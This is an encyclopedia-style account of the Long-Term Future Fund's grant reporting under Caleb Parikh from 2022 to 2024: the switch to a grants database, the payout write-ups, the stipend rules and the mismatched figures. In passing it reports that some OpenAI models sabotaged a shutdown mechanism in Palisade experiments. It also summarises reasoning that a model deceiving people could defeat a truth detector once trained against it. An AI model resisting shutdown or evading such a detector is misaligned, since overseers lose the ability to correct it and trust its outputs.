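# Caleb Parikh and the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports, 2022 to 2024

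## The fund, Parikh's role and the switch from reports to a database

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small and mid-sized grants to people working to reduce global catastrophic risks, chiefly those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and pandemics. It was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to establish where money and effort do the most good, and specifically of its longtermist branch, which holds that the effects of present actions on the far future matter greatly. Many grantees were individuals, including doctoral students, organisers of training programmes, and independent researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them). Donors gave to the fund, and a handful of fund managers chose which projects to support. The managers announced the fund's end in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down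 Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026).

A donor who delegates the choice in this way depends heavily on what the fund publishes. For years the fund published payout reports, which listed a period's grants and gave the managers' reasons for them. In October 2022 a public table of grants, without reasons, replaced the reports. Caleb Parikh, who led the organisation that ran the fund, announced the table. But the move away from full reporting had begun before he took over, and Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund at the time, has said that ending mandatory reports was her decision.

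### The organisation and Parikh's place in it

EA Funds ran the LTFF alongside three other funds: the Animal Welfare Fund, the Global Health and Development Fund, and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), which supported the effective altruism movement itself. Parikh wrote in the *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that EA Funds started in 2017 and separated from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), one of the movement's central bodies, in 2020. Both stayed inside the same parent charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation. EA Funds rejoined CEA in mid-2025, according to *A brief update on EA Funds, and a recruitment announcement*.

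Bergal joined the LTFF as a fund manager in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021. *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers* (Jonas_ and Deere, 2021) listed the new team as Bergal; Oliver Habryka, who runs the company behind the discussion site LessWrong; and the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave. "Jonas_" is the forum name of Jonas Vollmer, then executive director of EA Funds. In an advertisement for leadership roles, EA Funds also invited candidates to replace Vollmer, if one was strong enough.

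Parikh was leading EA Funds by 4 April 2022, when he introduced himself on the Effective Altruism Forum as the "new interim project lead for EA funds". He was posting as "calebp", in reply to a worried donor beneath the announcement by abergal and Jonas_ (2021), *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. By September 2023 his title no longer included "interim". For most of this time he was EA Funds' only full-time employee.

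Parikh was already leading EA Funds while Bergal chaired the LTFF. When payout reports returned in 2023, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) listed Bergal as chair and Parikh as one of six authors. Bergal had also worked since April 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker that supplied part of the LTFF's money, and in 2023 the two organisations agreed to separate more clearly. She planned to step down that October. The fund advertised for a full-time successor, but the next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), lists Parikh as "fund chair". He had called himself an interim chair in September 2023, but of the EAIF. In December 2025 a forum user, Ryan Carey, asked beneath the advertisement whether the fund had ever hired anyone.

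### From application to grant

*The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* (Linch, calebp and abergal, 2023) describes an imagined working day that shows how the stages fitted together. ("Linch" is Linchuan Zhang, a researcher who began volunteering for the fund in early 2022 and was working nearly full-time for EA Funds by September 2023.) The chair assigned each application to one manager, the primary evaluator, who read the proposal, looked at the applicant's earlier work, wrote notes and gave a tentative score. The application then went to a vote, in which other managers read the notes and tried to form their own view. The advertisement warns that this example assumes a more competent fund than the real one.

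Review was lighter in practice. In the managers' question-and-answer session on the forum, Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023), *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Habryka wrote that a single manager evaluated the vast majority of grants, and the chair then did a sanity check. Zhang wrote that two or three people rated each application. Daniel Eth, another manager, added that more people rated large grants and those close to the funding bar, the lowest rating at which the fund would pay. The accounts are compatible if the chair counts as the second rater and a third person rated the harder cases. After the managers approved a grant, staff at Effective Ventures did the legal checks and sent the money.

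Nearly everyone at the fund had another job. Managers generally gave it between 3 and 10 hours a week, and Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. Bergal thought the culture had suffered, and described a shift from "lively epistemic forum" to "solitary grantmaking machine". This also matters for reporting, because if only one manager and the chair examine the case for most grants, a published explanation is the first chance anyone else has to find a mistake in it.

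The fund's workload had grown quickly. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Part of the rise was deliberate, because Bergal, as chair, had replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. Applications rose about fourfold, but grants rose nearly eightfold. Since the fund explained only the grants it made, the work of explaining them all would have grown almost twice as fast as the number of applications.

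### What a full payout report contained

EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) gave readers information they later stopped getting. It covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795 in total and has a signed write-up for each, explaining why the fund made the grant. Six of the seven writers were the round's fund managers, three of whom were temporary guests. The seventh, Vollmer, explained a grant that had come through a separate fellowship programme.

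The write-ups give reasons for grants, often with numbers. Gleave defended a grant of $41,869 to an anonymous doctoral student at Oxford for things like home office equipment and a cleaning service. He reckoned that $20,000 a year might buy between 2 and 8 extra hours of productive work a week, or roughly $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very keen to buy an hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time at $50, weakly in favour at $100, and inclined against it at $200. He also estimated about a 25% chance that the student would not turn to directly relevant research within three years, in which case he would regret the grant.

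The write-ups gave as much space to doubts as to praise. Habryka surveyed past participants of AI Safety Camp, a programme where people try out safety research, before recommending $85,000 for it. He reported that some had benefited a great deal and none had noticed substantial harm, but that his old worry about the lack of mentoring still seemed right to him. Evan Hubinger called two of his five grants speculative and a third "pretty speculative". Five write-ups list the managers who stayed out of the vote and final discussion.

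Applicants could stay anonymous under this system, but they had to justify it. Two of the 27 grants went to unnamed people. Hubinger wrote of one that the fund would make an anonymous grant only if it found the applicant's reasons compelling, and that it had asked an outside researcher at OpenAI to review the grant as an extra check. Readers still learned the amount, the subject and the case for and against.

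The managers also spent time sending each write-up to the grantee before publication and considering what to leave out. Ozzie Gooen, one of the guest managers, guessed that it might take 10 hours to evaluate a typical $20,000 project well enough for the fund to be comfortable paying for it, not counting the time to write about it for the public.

### Optional reports, then a database

EA Funds first moved away from this model on 13 November 2021, months before Parikh introduced himself as project lead. Bergal and Vollmer announced that applicants to any of the four funds could now decline a public report. Refusing would "very rarely" affect the decision for individuals and new organisations, but it might slightly lower an established organisation's chances. If the managers were uneasy about spending EA Funds' money on a private grant, they might ask to pass the application to private donors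 or another large funder.

After the change, applicants no longer needed a compelling reason to avoid public reporting, because the fund presumed that there were many good ones. When donors objected in the comments, Bergal explained that several people had told the funds they were not applying because they did not want a public report. She sympathised with people who worried about their job prospects, for example, or who needed money for mental health support. She wanted the LTFF to become a good default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and judged that "the benefits to funding more people outweigh the costs to transparency".

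That privacy argument justifies leaving out some grants, but not saying less about grantees who are happy to appear. The case for shorter reports rested on the managers' time, and the LTFF's sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), was the first to make it publicly. In *EA Infrastructure Fund November 2021 grant recommendations*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) wrote that they were giving less detail than in the previous round because detailed reports competed directly with grantmaking. In the EAIF's next report, *September-December 2021*, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues said a new process was in preparation that would shorten the delay between a decision and its publication.

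The LTFF had come to publish its reports long after making the grants. *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2022) came out on 18 August 2022, nearly eight months after the end of the period it covered and about a year after the earliest grantees had received their money. Of its 34 grantees, two had asked for no public report.

Parikh announced the replacement two months later, on 18 October 2022, in *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database* (calebp, 2022). For each public grant, the new database listed the fund that made it, the grantee, a summary of the project and the amount. He hoped it would make the funds more accountable to donors and the wider movement, and help prospective applicants, who often asked him what kinds of project the funds supported. He wrote that the old reports "were excellent" but took up a great deal of the managers'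 time, which he would rather they spent on evaluating grants, and that the funds had released them much more slowly than he would have liked. Entries in the database would generally appear soon after payment.

The database improved on the reports in speed and coverage. A reader could see the public grants of all four funds in one place and, from February 2023, download them as a file for analysis. But it left out the managers' scores and reasoning. For example, a database entry for the alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose grant appeared in the May 2021 report, would hold his name, the sum of $35,000 and the phrase "Developing tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis". The report added that four of the six managers had given the application the maximum score, and that Hubinger would have backed Wentworth on the strength of his past work even without finding the project exciting.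 That reasoning gave donors something to disagree with beyond the topic and the amount.

Parikh saw the gap and, in a footnote, floated the idea of asking managers to pick a few grants each month and explain why they had been excited about them. He thought that the database and these highlights, "when we have time to write them", would keep most of the value of the old reports for much less work. Unlike the old reports, though, the highlights would seldom have covered doubtful grants, because managers would have chosen which grants to explain and chosen them for being exciting. Readers learn most about the fund's judgment from explanations of the doubtful grants.

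### Bergal's account of the trade

Bergal gave her own account in August 2023, in a long reflection on her time as chair. She wrote that she had stopped requiring the detailed reports because the fund felt overwhelmed with evaluating applications. She had hoped that individual managers would keep publishing explanations on their own. Zhang did write one post about lessons from grantmaking, but Bergal thought it obvious in hindsight that little would happen without her active encouragement.

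Bergal described the decision as a choice between "contributing to the epistemic commons", or adding to what everyone in the field can read, check and learn from, and making more good grants. Both the end of mandatory write-ups and the policy of optional reporting gave up some of that public knowledge in order to make more good grants. She had always believed more in grantmaking, at least for the LTFF, and still thought both trades were good, though she accepted that others could reasonably disagree and regretted that the fund had not published more.

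The value of the switch depends partly on how many hours it saved. If each write-up took two hours, an assumption made only for illustration, the 263 grants of March 2022 to March 2023 would have needed 526 hours. A single manager who gave the fund 10 hours a week and spent them all on write-ups would need about 53 weeks, or about 175 weeks at 3 hours a week. Using Habryka's figure of 1.5 full-time posts, at 2,000 hours a year each, the write-ups would have taken about 18% of the fund's total working time. On the same assumption, write-ups for the 34 grants of 2020 would have taken 68 hours.

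Lack of time was therefore a serious objection to complete reports, but a much weaker one to partial reports. Explaining one grant in ten, chosen at random so that weak grants were as likely to be picked as strong ones, would have taken the whole team about 52 hours over the year, or an hour a week. The fund could have spared that time even in its busiest months. By Bergal's own account, the fund lacked someone to insist on it. That task fell more to her, as chair, than to Parikh, though as head of EA Funds he could have pressed for the highlights he had proposed.

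When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, a major funder of the same kinds of work collapsed with it. The LTFF then received more applications and found each decision harder. The collapse didn't cause the switch from reports to a database, because the database was already a few weeks old, but it did change the fund's relationship with its donors. By the summer of 2023 the LTFF was short of money and trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy. Bergal guessed that payout reports would appear somewhat more often as the fund did more of its own fundraising.

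## The report for January 2022 to April 2023

The fund revived its payout report because it needed to raise money. On 2 August 2023 Bergal and colleagues published a report covering January 2022 to April 2023, which Bergal began with an appeal for donations. The fund was spending about $1 million a month, had $992,870 in reserve on 3 July, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. To help the fund find other donors, it offered $2 for every $1 that small donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million. Claire Zabel, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, explained that the match was meant to amplify people outside the organisation who had evaluated the fund and thought it a good place to give. To evaluate the fund, such people needed to know the reasons for its grants, which were not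 in the grants database.

Parikh estimated that the fund would receive about $120,000 a month in donations by default, or $360,000 with Open Philanthropy's match, which would leave $640,000 a month of worthwhile projects unfunded. He thought another $213,000 a month from the public, once matched, would close the gap. That was slightly optimistic, because Open Philanthropy had capped its match at $3.5 million, and matching the roughly $2 million that donors would then have given over six months would have cost $4 million. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December.

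The shortage had already led the managers to raise the funding bar at the end of 2022. Bergal calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By the summer of 2023, the managers had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the new bar.

### What the report covered

The managers recommended $13.0 million in this period and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. They accepted 50.0% of the applications they fully evaluated and 37.4% of all applications, which implies they turned away about a quarter without a full evaluation.

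Fifteen grants, under 5% of all the grants in the report, have a write-up. The sums in those write-ups add up to about $1.61 million. That is roughly as much as the fund explained in May 2021, but now only about an eighth of the money granted.

Every other public grant has one line giving its purpose, amount and month. More than 60 of these lines, including one for $250,000 towards a large conference, don't name the recipient. The largest grant on the list, $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI for a new academic group, has only one line, as does a $100,000 video game grant that donors later criticised. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked that their grants not be reported publicly.

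The managers gave no rule for choosing which grants to explain, but they did not pick only successes. Zhang wrote about a $200,000 grant to the founders of Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. It was his first substantial investigation, and he had backed the grant mainly because he wanted three strong engineers working on effective altruist projects as a team. He first wrote that he had felt shaky about the grant but now felt very good about it. In June 2023 he added that he had grown more confused about its value, because start-up valuations had fallen and money had become much scarcer in the movement.

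### Parikh's four write-ups

Parikh explained four grants totaling $497,667. His longest write-up covers a $72,827 grant for a two-day workshop in Tokyo, which the AI safety company Conjecture ran with Araya, a Japanese AI company. Parikh knew of very little outreach about AI safety among strong researchers in Asia. The workshop was meant to bring together about 20 alignment researchers from the US and UK and about 20 mostly senior Japanese AI researchers, in the hope that some of the Japanese researchers would take up safety work. He trusted Conjecture to run the event well.

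He was less sure that he wanted to strengthen Conjecture. He had concerns about its chief executive's integrity and judgement, and wondered whether the conference would give the company more influence. He also saw a problem with funding single projects at organisations that have flexible money of their own, because they have an incentive to request funding for their most attractive project and spend the money this frees up on something less useful. Parikh judged that these considerations made the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been, though he did not think the figure especially reliable. Taken literally, it means that paying $72,827 for the workshop was justified only if the workshop looked worth about $291,000 before he applied the discount.

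Parikh checked the Western guest list and felt good about it, but he looked only briefly at the Japanese one because he did not know the field there. The organisers admitted in Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* that Araya had handled the Japanese invitations, that they had not tried to assess anyone's competence beforehand either, and that some participants did not seem very skilled. They also said they had sent the first invitations before the fund answered, hoping to learn in time whether they could pay for travel. The workshop might therefore have gone ahead in some form without the grant, which supports Parikh's discount. But the organisers credited the grant with bringing some guests who would not otherwise have come.

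The Japan Alignment Conference took place on 11 and 12 March 2023, according to its *Event details*. The workshop drew 65 people, 17 of them online, and 91% of survey respondents would recommend it to a friend. Nearly all the Japanese respondents had learned something about alignment. Participants who already knew the subject probably made no progress in their research, and some thought they had wasted their time. Conjecture could not yet tell whether the workshop had started a lasting conversation or just left "a few bright students and companies chatting about alignment".

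Later events suggest that the conversation lasted. Parikh added to his write-up that some Japanese attendees were thinking of founding an alignment organisation. In June 2024, *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) presented a non-profit called the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), whose co-founder Ryota Kanai runs Araya and had co-organised the workshop. ALIGN had about 100 active members in its online workspace and was about to launch the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. It opened a new chapter in January 2026. Takahashi does not credit the workshop, and Japan's government had by then set up its own AI safety institute, so the workshop can be given only part of the credit. Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was coming to an end.

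The table of grants also lists the workshop, with three people's names, a description of the event, the amount ($72,827) and the month (February 2023). A reader could use this entry to confirm that the event took place and compare its cost with that of other events. But the entry does not mention Conjecture, so a donor who shared Parikh's doubts about the company would have to recognise its employees' names to know there was anything to ask about. The same donor could use the write-up to dispute the size of the discount, look for earlier outreach in Japan, or compare Parikh's uncertainty about the guests with what the organisers found.

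The largest of Parikh's four grants was $316,000 in June 2022 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme in Berkeley that paired new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. When the programme began, junior researchers often found mentors by sending cold emails or meeting someone at a conference. Bergal had evaluated the grant, and Parikh later wrote the explanation with hindsight. He reported that the programme had grown from seven mentors to 15, that it had many more qualified applicants than places, and that the vast majority of fellows described a good experience. He had reservations because fellows had fewer natural routes into a supervised job than interns at a research organisation.

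Parikh did not give the number of fellows or estimate how many went on to do useful research. He mentioned that many had received LTFF grants, but that is weak evidence, because the fund was judging the results of a programme it had funded. Seven later grants in the table paid people to continue work or training from the programme. They totalled $461,480, more than the fund had paid for the programme itself. By the summer of 2025 the programme, now called simply MATS, was on its eighth cohort.

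The fund granted the philosopher Robert Long $10,840 to pay for people to attend a workshop on whether current and near-term AI systems could be conscious. Parikh found it worrying that so few people studied the question. He thought it plausible that people would create many copies of AI systems and, partly because they did not know the systems' preferences, use them in ways they would consider immoral on reflection. He considered Long an excellent fit, with a doctorate supervised by the philosopher of mind David Chalmers and experience running a similar workshop.

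He expressed no reservations about this grant and did not explain how it served the fund's aim of improving the long-term future. When a reader on the forum asked about this, someone outside the fund replied that humanity would eventually have to settle which AI systems are conscious, and that studying current ones was a reasonable way to begin. The workshop was supposed to produce a report applying theories of consciousness to existing systems. Long and his colleague Patrick Butlin published such a report, with 17 co-authors, later in August 2023. By 2025 Long was running Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the welfare of AI systems.

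The fund gave Jeffrey Ladish $98,000 to start Palisade Research, which would assess cybersecurity and alignment risks and explain them to the public, AI companies and governments. Parikh thought this could increase political support for slowing AI down, and he was especially keen on demonstrations of AI systems' hacking abilities. Ladish had worked on information security at several organisations, including the AI company Anthropic. Parikh was generally sceptical of people who took up policy-related work without first having a lower-stakes job in a similar area. He made an exception because Ladish seemed sensible about the risks and was developing plans with more experienced policy professionals.

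The case for Palisade rests heavily on that impression of one person. Parikh offered no evidence that demonstrations change policy, and did not describe the harm that a badly handled one might do. In 2025 Palisade published the sort of demonstration he wanted, experiments in which some of OpenAI's models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. When the report came out, the fund had approved this grant and Long's but had not yet paid them.

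### Paying independent researchers

Three of Parikh's four grants went to an event or a programme, and the fourth to a new organisation. Some of his colleagues were explaining salaries for researchers without an employer, where the grantmaker has little to judge except the person and the research idea. Habryka and Thomas Larsen, a guest manager, explained these grants quite differently in the write-ups by Bergal and colleagues.

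Habryka recommended $220,000 for Alexander Turner to spend a year on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI system, and on shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values. He disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research, but thought the fund's grants to Turner, which began with $30,000 in 2020, were probably among its best in recent years. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected from an approach he considered likely to fail. Habryka thought it more important to reward work that showed he had been partly wrong than work whose effects he could already predict.

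This is a good reason for a fund not to support only the theories its managers like, but a reader cannot easily check it. The main evidence is how Turner's research had changed Habryka's mind, and Habryka wrote that he lacked the space and time to explain that in depth. He was more specific in his criticism that Turner had been too formal in presenting his theorems about why AI systems might seek power, and that people kept reading more into them than they showed.

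Turner later joined Google DeepMind, which fits one assumption behind the size of his grant, that he could have worked in industry instead. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) wrote that he spent months trying to stop Google from selling AI to the Pentagon without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and left after it signed such a deal. The OECD's AI incident monitor also lists his resignation, under *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

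Habryka had even less direct evidence about Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 for work on a mathematical theory of learning agents. The grant covered half of Kosoy's pay for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment organisation, paid the other half. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the theory and had found nobody who could explain it to him straightforwardly. He relied on positive references and Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. He guessed that the work would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but said he was deferring to others so much that he did not particularly trust his own predictions.

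Larsen recommended $167,480 for four SERI MATS fellows to extend "Discovering Latent Knowledge", a paper by Collin Burns and colleagues. Burns's method searches a language model's internal activity for a direction that tracks whether a statement is true. It relies on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The fellows wanted to consider two statements at a time, which would let them use more rules of probability, such as the rule that "p and q" can't be more probable than p alone.

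Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed. He was lukewarm about how much it would help. He thought the method might help a company notice that its system was deceiving people, but he expected it to stop working once the company trained the system against the detector. The company would then know about the problem without being able to fix it. He still saw value in a warning that might persuade people to stop in time. As for the team, he noted that none of the four had an established research record and that their ideas "don't seem amazing". But strong references from Burns and John Wentworth made him much more excited. Wentworth was a SERI MATS mentor and had himself received $180,000 from the fund in September 2022.

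Larsen also considered what would happen without the grant to Joseph Bloom, who received $50,000 to study the inner workings of decision transformers, a type of AI model. Bloom would look for other funding, and then for an engineering job at a safety organisation. Larsen thought people were generally more productive in organisations than on their own, and encouraged Bloom to apply for such jobs. But the jobs were very competitive, and Larsen thought it would be great to fund the independent research if Bloom did not get one. Bloom had also already found circuits, or working parts, in a small decision transformer.

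Outsiders can challenge Larsen's reasons more easily than Habryka's. A researcher who thinks a detector would survive training can dispute that point with Larsen, but a critic of the Kosoy grant would have to argue with referees Habryka did not name.

### How the fund set stipends

This was also the first of these reports to include a general rule for pay, in an appendix Parikh wrote at the legal team's request. The fund often offered roughly 70% of what it expected the grantee to earn in industry, especially to new and unproven grantees. A manager estimated the industry salary for similar work in the same place, then compared 70% of it with the applicant's request. If the two were close, the fund paid what the applicant had asked for. If not, the manager considered changing the amount, and was more likely to lower a high request than to raise a low one. The chair and Parikh then reviewed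 the amount.

The discount was a compromise. Habryka wanted to pay enough that talented people would not all leave for industry, but not so much that the fund attracted people looking for easy money with little supervision. Parikh pointed out that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies, and that a grant came without health insurance, an office or much security. A forum reader asked why the fund did not use academic pay as its benchmark, since so many grantees did academic research. One reply was that professors' compensation includes prestige and tenure, which the LTFF could not offer.

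The rule is consistent with a wide range of industry salaries. At 70%, Turner's $220,000 corresponds to an industry salary of about $314,000. But Habryka also thought self-employed people should receive 20–40% more, to cover costs an employer would normally bear. If he added that on top, the same grant corresponds to a salary of about $224,000 to $262,000, and at the lower end Turner would have been giving up almost nothing. Habryka had not settled on the right principles, and since the collapse of FTX he had wondered whether the fund should pay substantially less and accept losing some talent.

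### Where the figures disagree

Bergal and colleagues gave some amounts twice, and the amounts do not always match. In Bergal's write-up, a retreat for the winners of an alignment research contest cost $54,543, but the list of highlights and the table of grants both give $72,000. Zhang wrote that Solomon Sia received $71,000 for "consultation and recommendations" on how the US regulates prediction markets. The table lists $138,000 for Sia to "lobby" the regulator and legalise such markets. The difference in purpose matters because US law limits how much lobbying a charity can do. Ladish's grant is missing from the table. The report's heading puts total grants at $12.6 million, which is neither the sum recommended nor the sum paid.

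Some of these gaps may exist because the fund eventually paid a different amount from what the managers approved. The gaps for the two mismatched grants add up to $84,457, less than 1% of the money paid out, but these are two of only 14 grants that have both a write-up and a line in the table. For nearly all the others, the report gives only one figure, so readers can't check it against a second.

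## The report for May 2023 to March 2024 and the composite grants

The fund published its next payout report on 12 June 2024. It covers the eleven months from May 2023 to March 2024. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers recommended $6,290,550 in that period and paid out $5,363,105 in 141 grants. They rejected 153 of 825 applications without a full evaluation and accepted 159 of the other 672, or 23.7%. In the previous period they had accepted half of the applications they fully evaluated. Average monthly spending fell from about $760,000 to about $488,000.

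Much of the drop came from the shortage of money. The managers raised the funding bar several times until about September 2023, then lowered it as donations and Open Philanthropy's match came in. By the time of the report, the bar was roughly back to its early 2023 level.

### Six highlights by one writer

Six managers wrote the previous report. Zhang wrote all the grant write-ups in this one, and each grant's primary evaluator reviewed the text. The version on EA Funds' website covers six "highlighted grants", worth $319,405, or 6% of the money paid out. The forum version by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues includes a seventh, about $40,680 towards Gabriel Mukobi's master's degree at Stanford.

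Parikh, by then the fund's chair (interim chair in one line of the report), is one of nine listed authors. He signed no write-up, so readers cannot tell from the report which judgements were his. He had explained one grant in the table, the $98,000 for Palisade Research, in the previous report, before the fund paid it.

Zhang chose grants that he found interesting and that covered a fairly wide range of the fund's work. He warned in a footnote that these grants were probably unlike the average grant and "certainly" unlike the marginal one, which is the grant an extra donation would fund. The largest grant in the table, $275,000 to an unnamed recipient for an AI interpretability platform, has one sentence of explanation, as does the $272,800 grant to Apart Research, which runs short research events and fellowships.

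Zhang did include weaknesses. The fund gave $121,575 to Robert Miles, whose AI safety videos typically draw 100,000 to 200,000 views, but Zhang noted that Miles had not released a new one in a year. The fund gave another $40,000 for turning research on steering language models into academic papers. Zhang worried that better steering could also make AI more profitable and speed up its development. He guessed that the fund had decided correctly, but wrote that the managers often found such cases hard.

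**Joshua Clymer** received $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical AI safety project. He wanted to know whether a model that learns to follow instructions on one kind of task will also follow them on very different tasks, or will pick up the quirks of the people who graded it. His method, called sandwiching, trains the model on data from a non-expert who cannot judge its answers, then has an expert evaluate the result. This imitates people supervising systems that know more than they do.

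The published result was that reward models, which score other models' answers during training, did not learn by default to judge whether an answer followed the instruction. Instead, they favoured personas that resembled internet text. In Zhang's summary, models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks do not naturally do so on hard ones, even when they probably have the knowledge they need.

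An outsider can easily assess this grant because it paid for one set of experiments and the paper is public. But the average grant was 25 times as large, and most other grants paid for somebody's time, which is much harder to connect to a particular result.

**Logan Smith** received $40,000, one of a series of six-month stipends the fund had been paying for two years. Smith's team worked on sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers can then try to interpret each feature. The team found many features that people could interpret, and Anthropic published similar work. Together, the two efforts seemed to Zhang to be among the most meaningful advances in AI safety and interpretability in 2023.

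A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft and strongly disagreed, and Zhang published the objection. The critic thought Anthropic's work, which had appeared at around the same time, was much more valuable because only it contained enough evidence to persuade other researchers that the method was worth extending. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and said he lacked the expertise to judge. A forum reader asked whether the critic had a conflict of interest and was told that the critic did not work at Anthropic.

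If the critic was right, the field would have taken up sparse autoencoders at about the same time without the fund's money. The grants could still have been worthwhile as training, since Zhang believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the researchers. The manager who evaluated Smith's application might have been able to answer the technical objection, but the write-up doesn't, which is a drawback of having one person explain every manager's grants. The write-up's heading also doesn't mention autoencoders, and describes the grant as paying for language-model tools to assist alignment researchers.

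The fund later became stricter about grants for this kind of interpretability work. The managers thought other funders and employers now supported it better, partly because of advances by the fund's own grantees.

### One enthusiast and two doubters

**Alignment Ecosystem Development** received $99,330, including $66,000 for stipends, to maintain about 15 projects for people interested in AI safety, such as a map of the field and a large collection of questions and answers. The primary evaluator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers examined it in detail and were not convinced that it met the standard for funding.

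Habryka was excited about the grant, though not especially keen on any single project. He had heard of many people benefiting from the group's help, and thought that good infrastructure often helps many people in ways that are hard to document. Other managers thought the group might be taking on too many projects. They also questioned the quality of its work, and feared that newcomers who discovered AI safety through these websites might be unimpressed with the whole field. The managers put the grant to a vote, and it passed.

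Zhang explained that the fund generally leaned towards funding a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were more neutral. This follows from hits-based giving, which accepts many disappointing grants for the sake of a few very large successes. A grant that everyone mildly likes may have little chance of becoming one of those successes, and a very excited manager may have noticed potential that colleagues missed.

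The fund's scoring system did not produce this lean by itself. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023, Zhang and Parikh explain that managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and that the fund paid if the average exceeded a threshold, which was then 2.9. If one of three managers gave an application 5, the other two had to average more than 1.85 for it to pass. If both were neutral and gave it 0, the average would be 1.67 and the application would fail. Three managers who each gave a lukewarm 3 would approve the grant.

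So for a grant to pass, the enthusiast's colleagues must mildly favour it or avoid giving it low scores. Zhang did not publish the scores for this grant, so readers cannot tell how it passed. The scores were also a crude guide to possible hits, because managers mainly used them to express how likely a grant was to meet the funding bar, not how much good it might do.

The rule has a drawback even when managers apply it as intended. When several people judge the same uncertain project, the most enthusiastic is the most likely to have overestimated it. Some of the doubts in this case were also about harm to the field's reputation, and a large possible benefit does not remove that risk.

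### Anonymised and unreported grants

The report lists 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, anonymously at their request. It omits another 13, who received $529,819. The full table, in the LessWrong version by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, has 122 lines. With the six highlights and the 13 unreported grants, that makes 141, which matches the reported total, so the total seems to include the unreported grants. If so, anonymised grants made up 18% of all grants and 15% of the money, and unreported grants made up 9% and 10%.

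Only the unreported grants can be compared with the previous report, because Bergal, Zhang and colleagues counted 52 unreported grantees but gave no figure for requests for anonymity. If the earlier total of 327 grants also includes the unreported ones, their share fell from 16% of grants to 9%. Their share of the money fell less, from 12% to 10%, because the average unreported grant grew from about $27,000 to about $41,000.

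The stated total for anonymised grants does not match the individual entries. The 24 unnamed lines in the table and the one unnamed highlight add up to $1,008,613, which is $218,362 more than the stated total. The table may show what the managers approved, while the total may show what the fund paid. Eleven of the table's lines are also dated April 2024, after the period had ended.

The missing grants probably include a disproportionate share of policy work. A forum reader noticed that almost everything in the report was technical and asked why the fund did so little on AI policy. According to the reply, the main reason was that few people applied for such grants, but the effective altruism "brand" also made it difficult to publicise the policy grants the fund did make. Someone who judged the fund's priorities from the table would therefore underestimate its policy work by an unknown amount.

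Zhang raised his own doubts about anonymity in the write-up of a $17,000 grant for which he was the primary evaluator. The grant topped up the income of an unnamed researcher studying security weaknesses in new biotechnology. Zhang had relied more than he would have liked on an academic in the field and a second biosecurity researcher, both of whom were positive. He thought this might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, though he saw real risks in the work.

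Zhang wrote that he did not love making anonymous grants and had turned slightly against them over the past year. He thought the option existed to protect people with sensitive personal reasons, or occasionally to keep dangerous information confidential. He suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying, which he found understandable but thought left everyone else less well informed. Another manager who read a draft disagreed with this change of mind, but Zhang did not give the manager's name or reasons.

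Zhang said about 10% of the grants were anonymous, and hoped that describing one would make them less of a "black box" to small donors. In the report, 25 of the 141 grants were anonymous, or about 18%.

### What the next dollar would buy

The fund pays for its highest-rated applications first, so an extra donation goes to applications that it would otherwise have narrowly turned down. Even a complete account of past grants would therefore not show donors what their own money would do. The managers could not publish the narrowly rejected applications, because the applicants had a right to privacy, so they wrote fictional ones.

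For the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2023 post, Parikh ranked all the applications from the previous six months by average score and worked out how far down the list various budgets would reach. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each band, and Zhang altered and combined them. In the resulting examples, with only $100,000 to spend over six months, the fund might pay $40,000 for a vital senior contractor at a leading safety organisation. With $10 million, it might also spend $2,000 on sending a doctoral student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly important.

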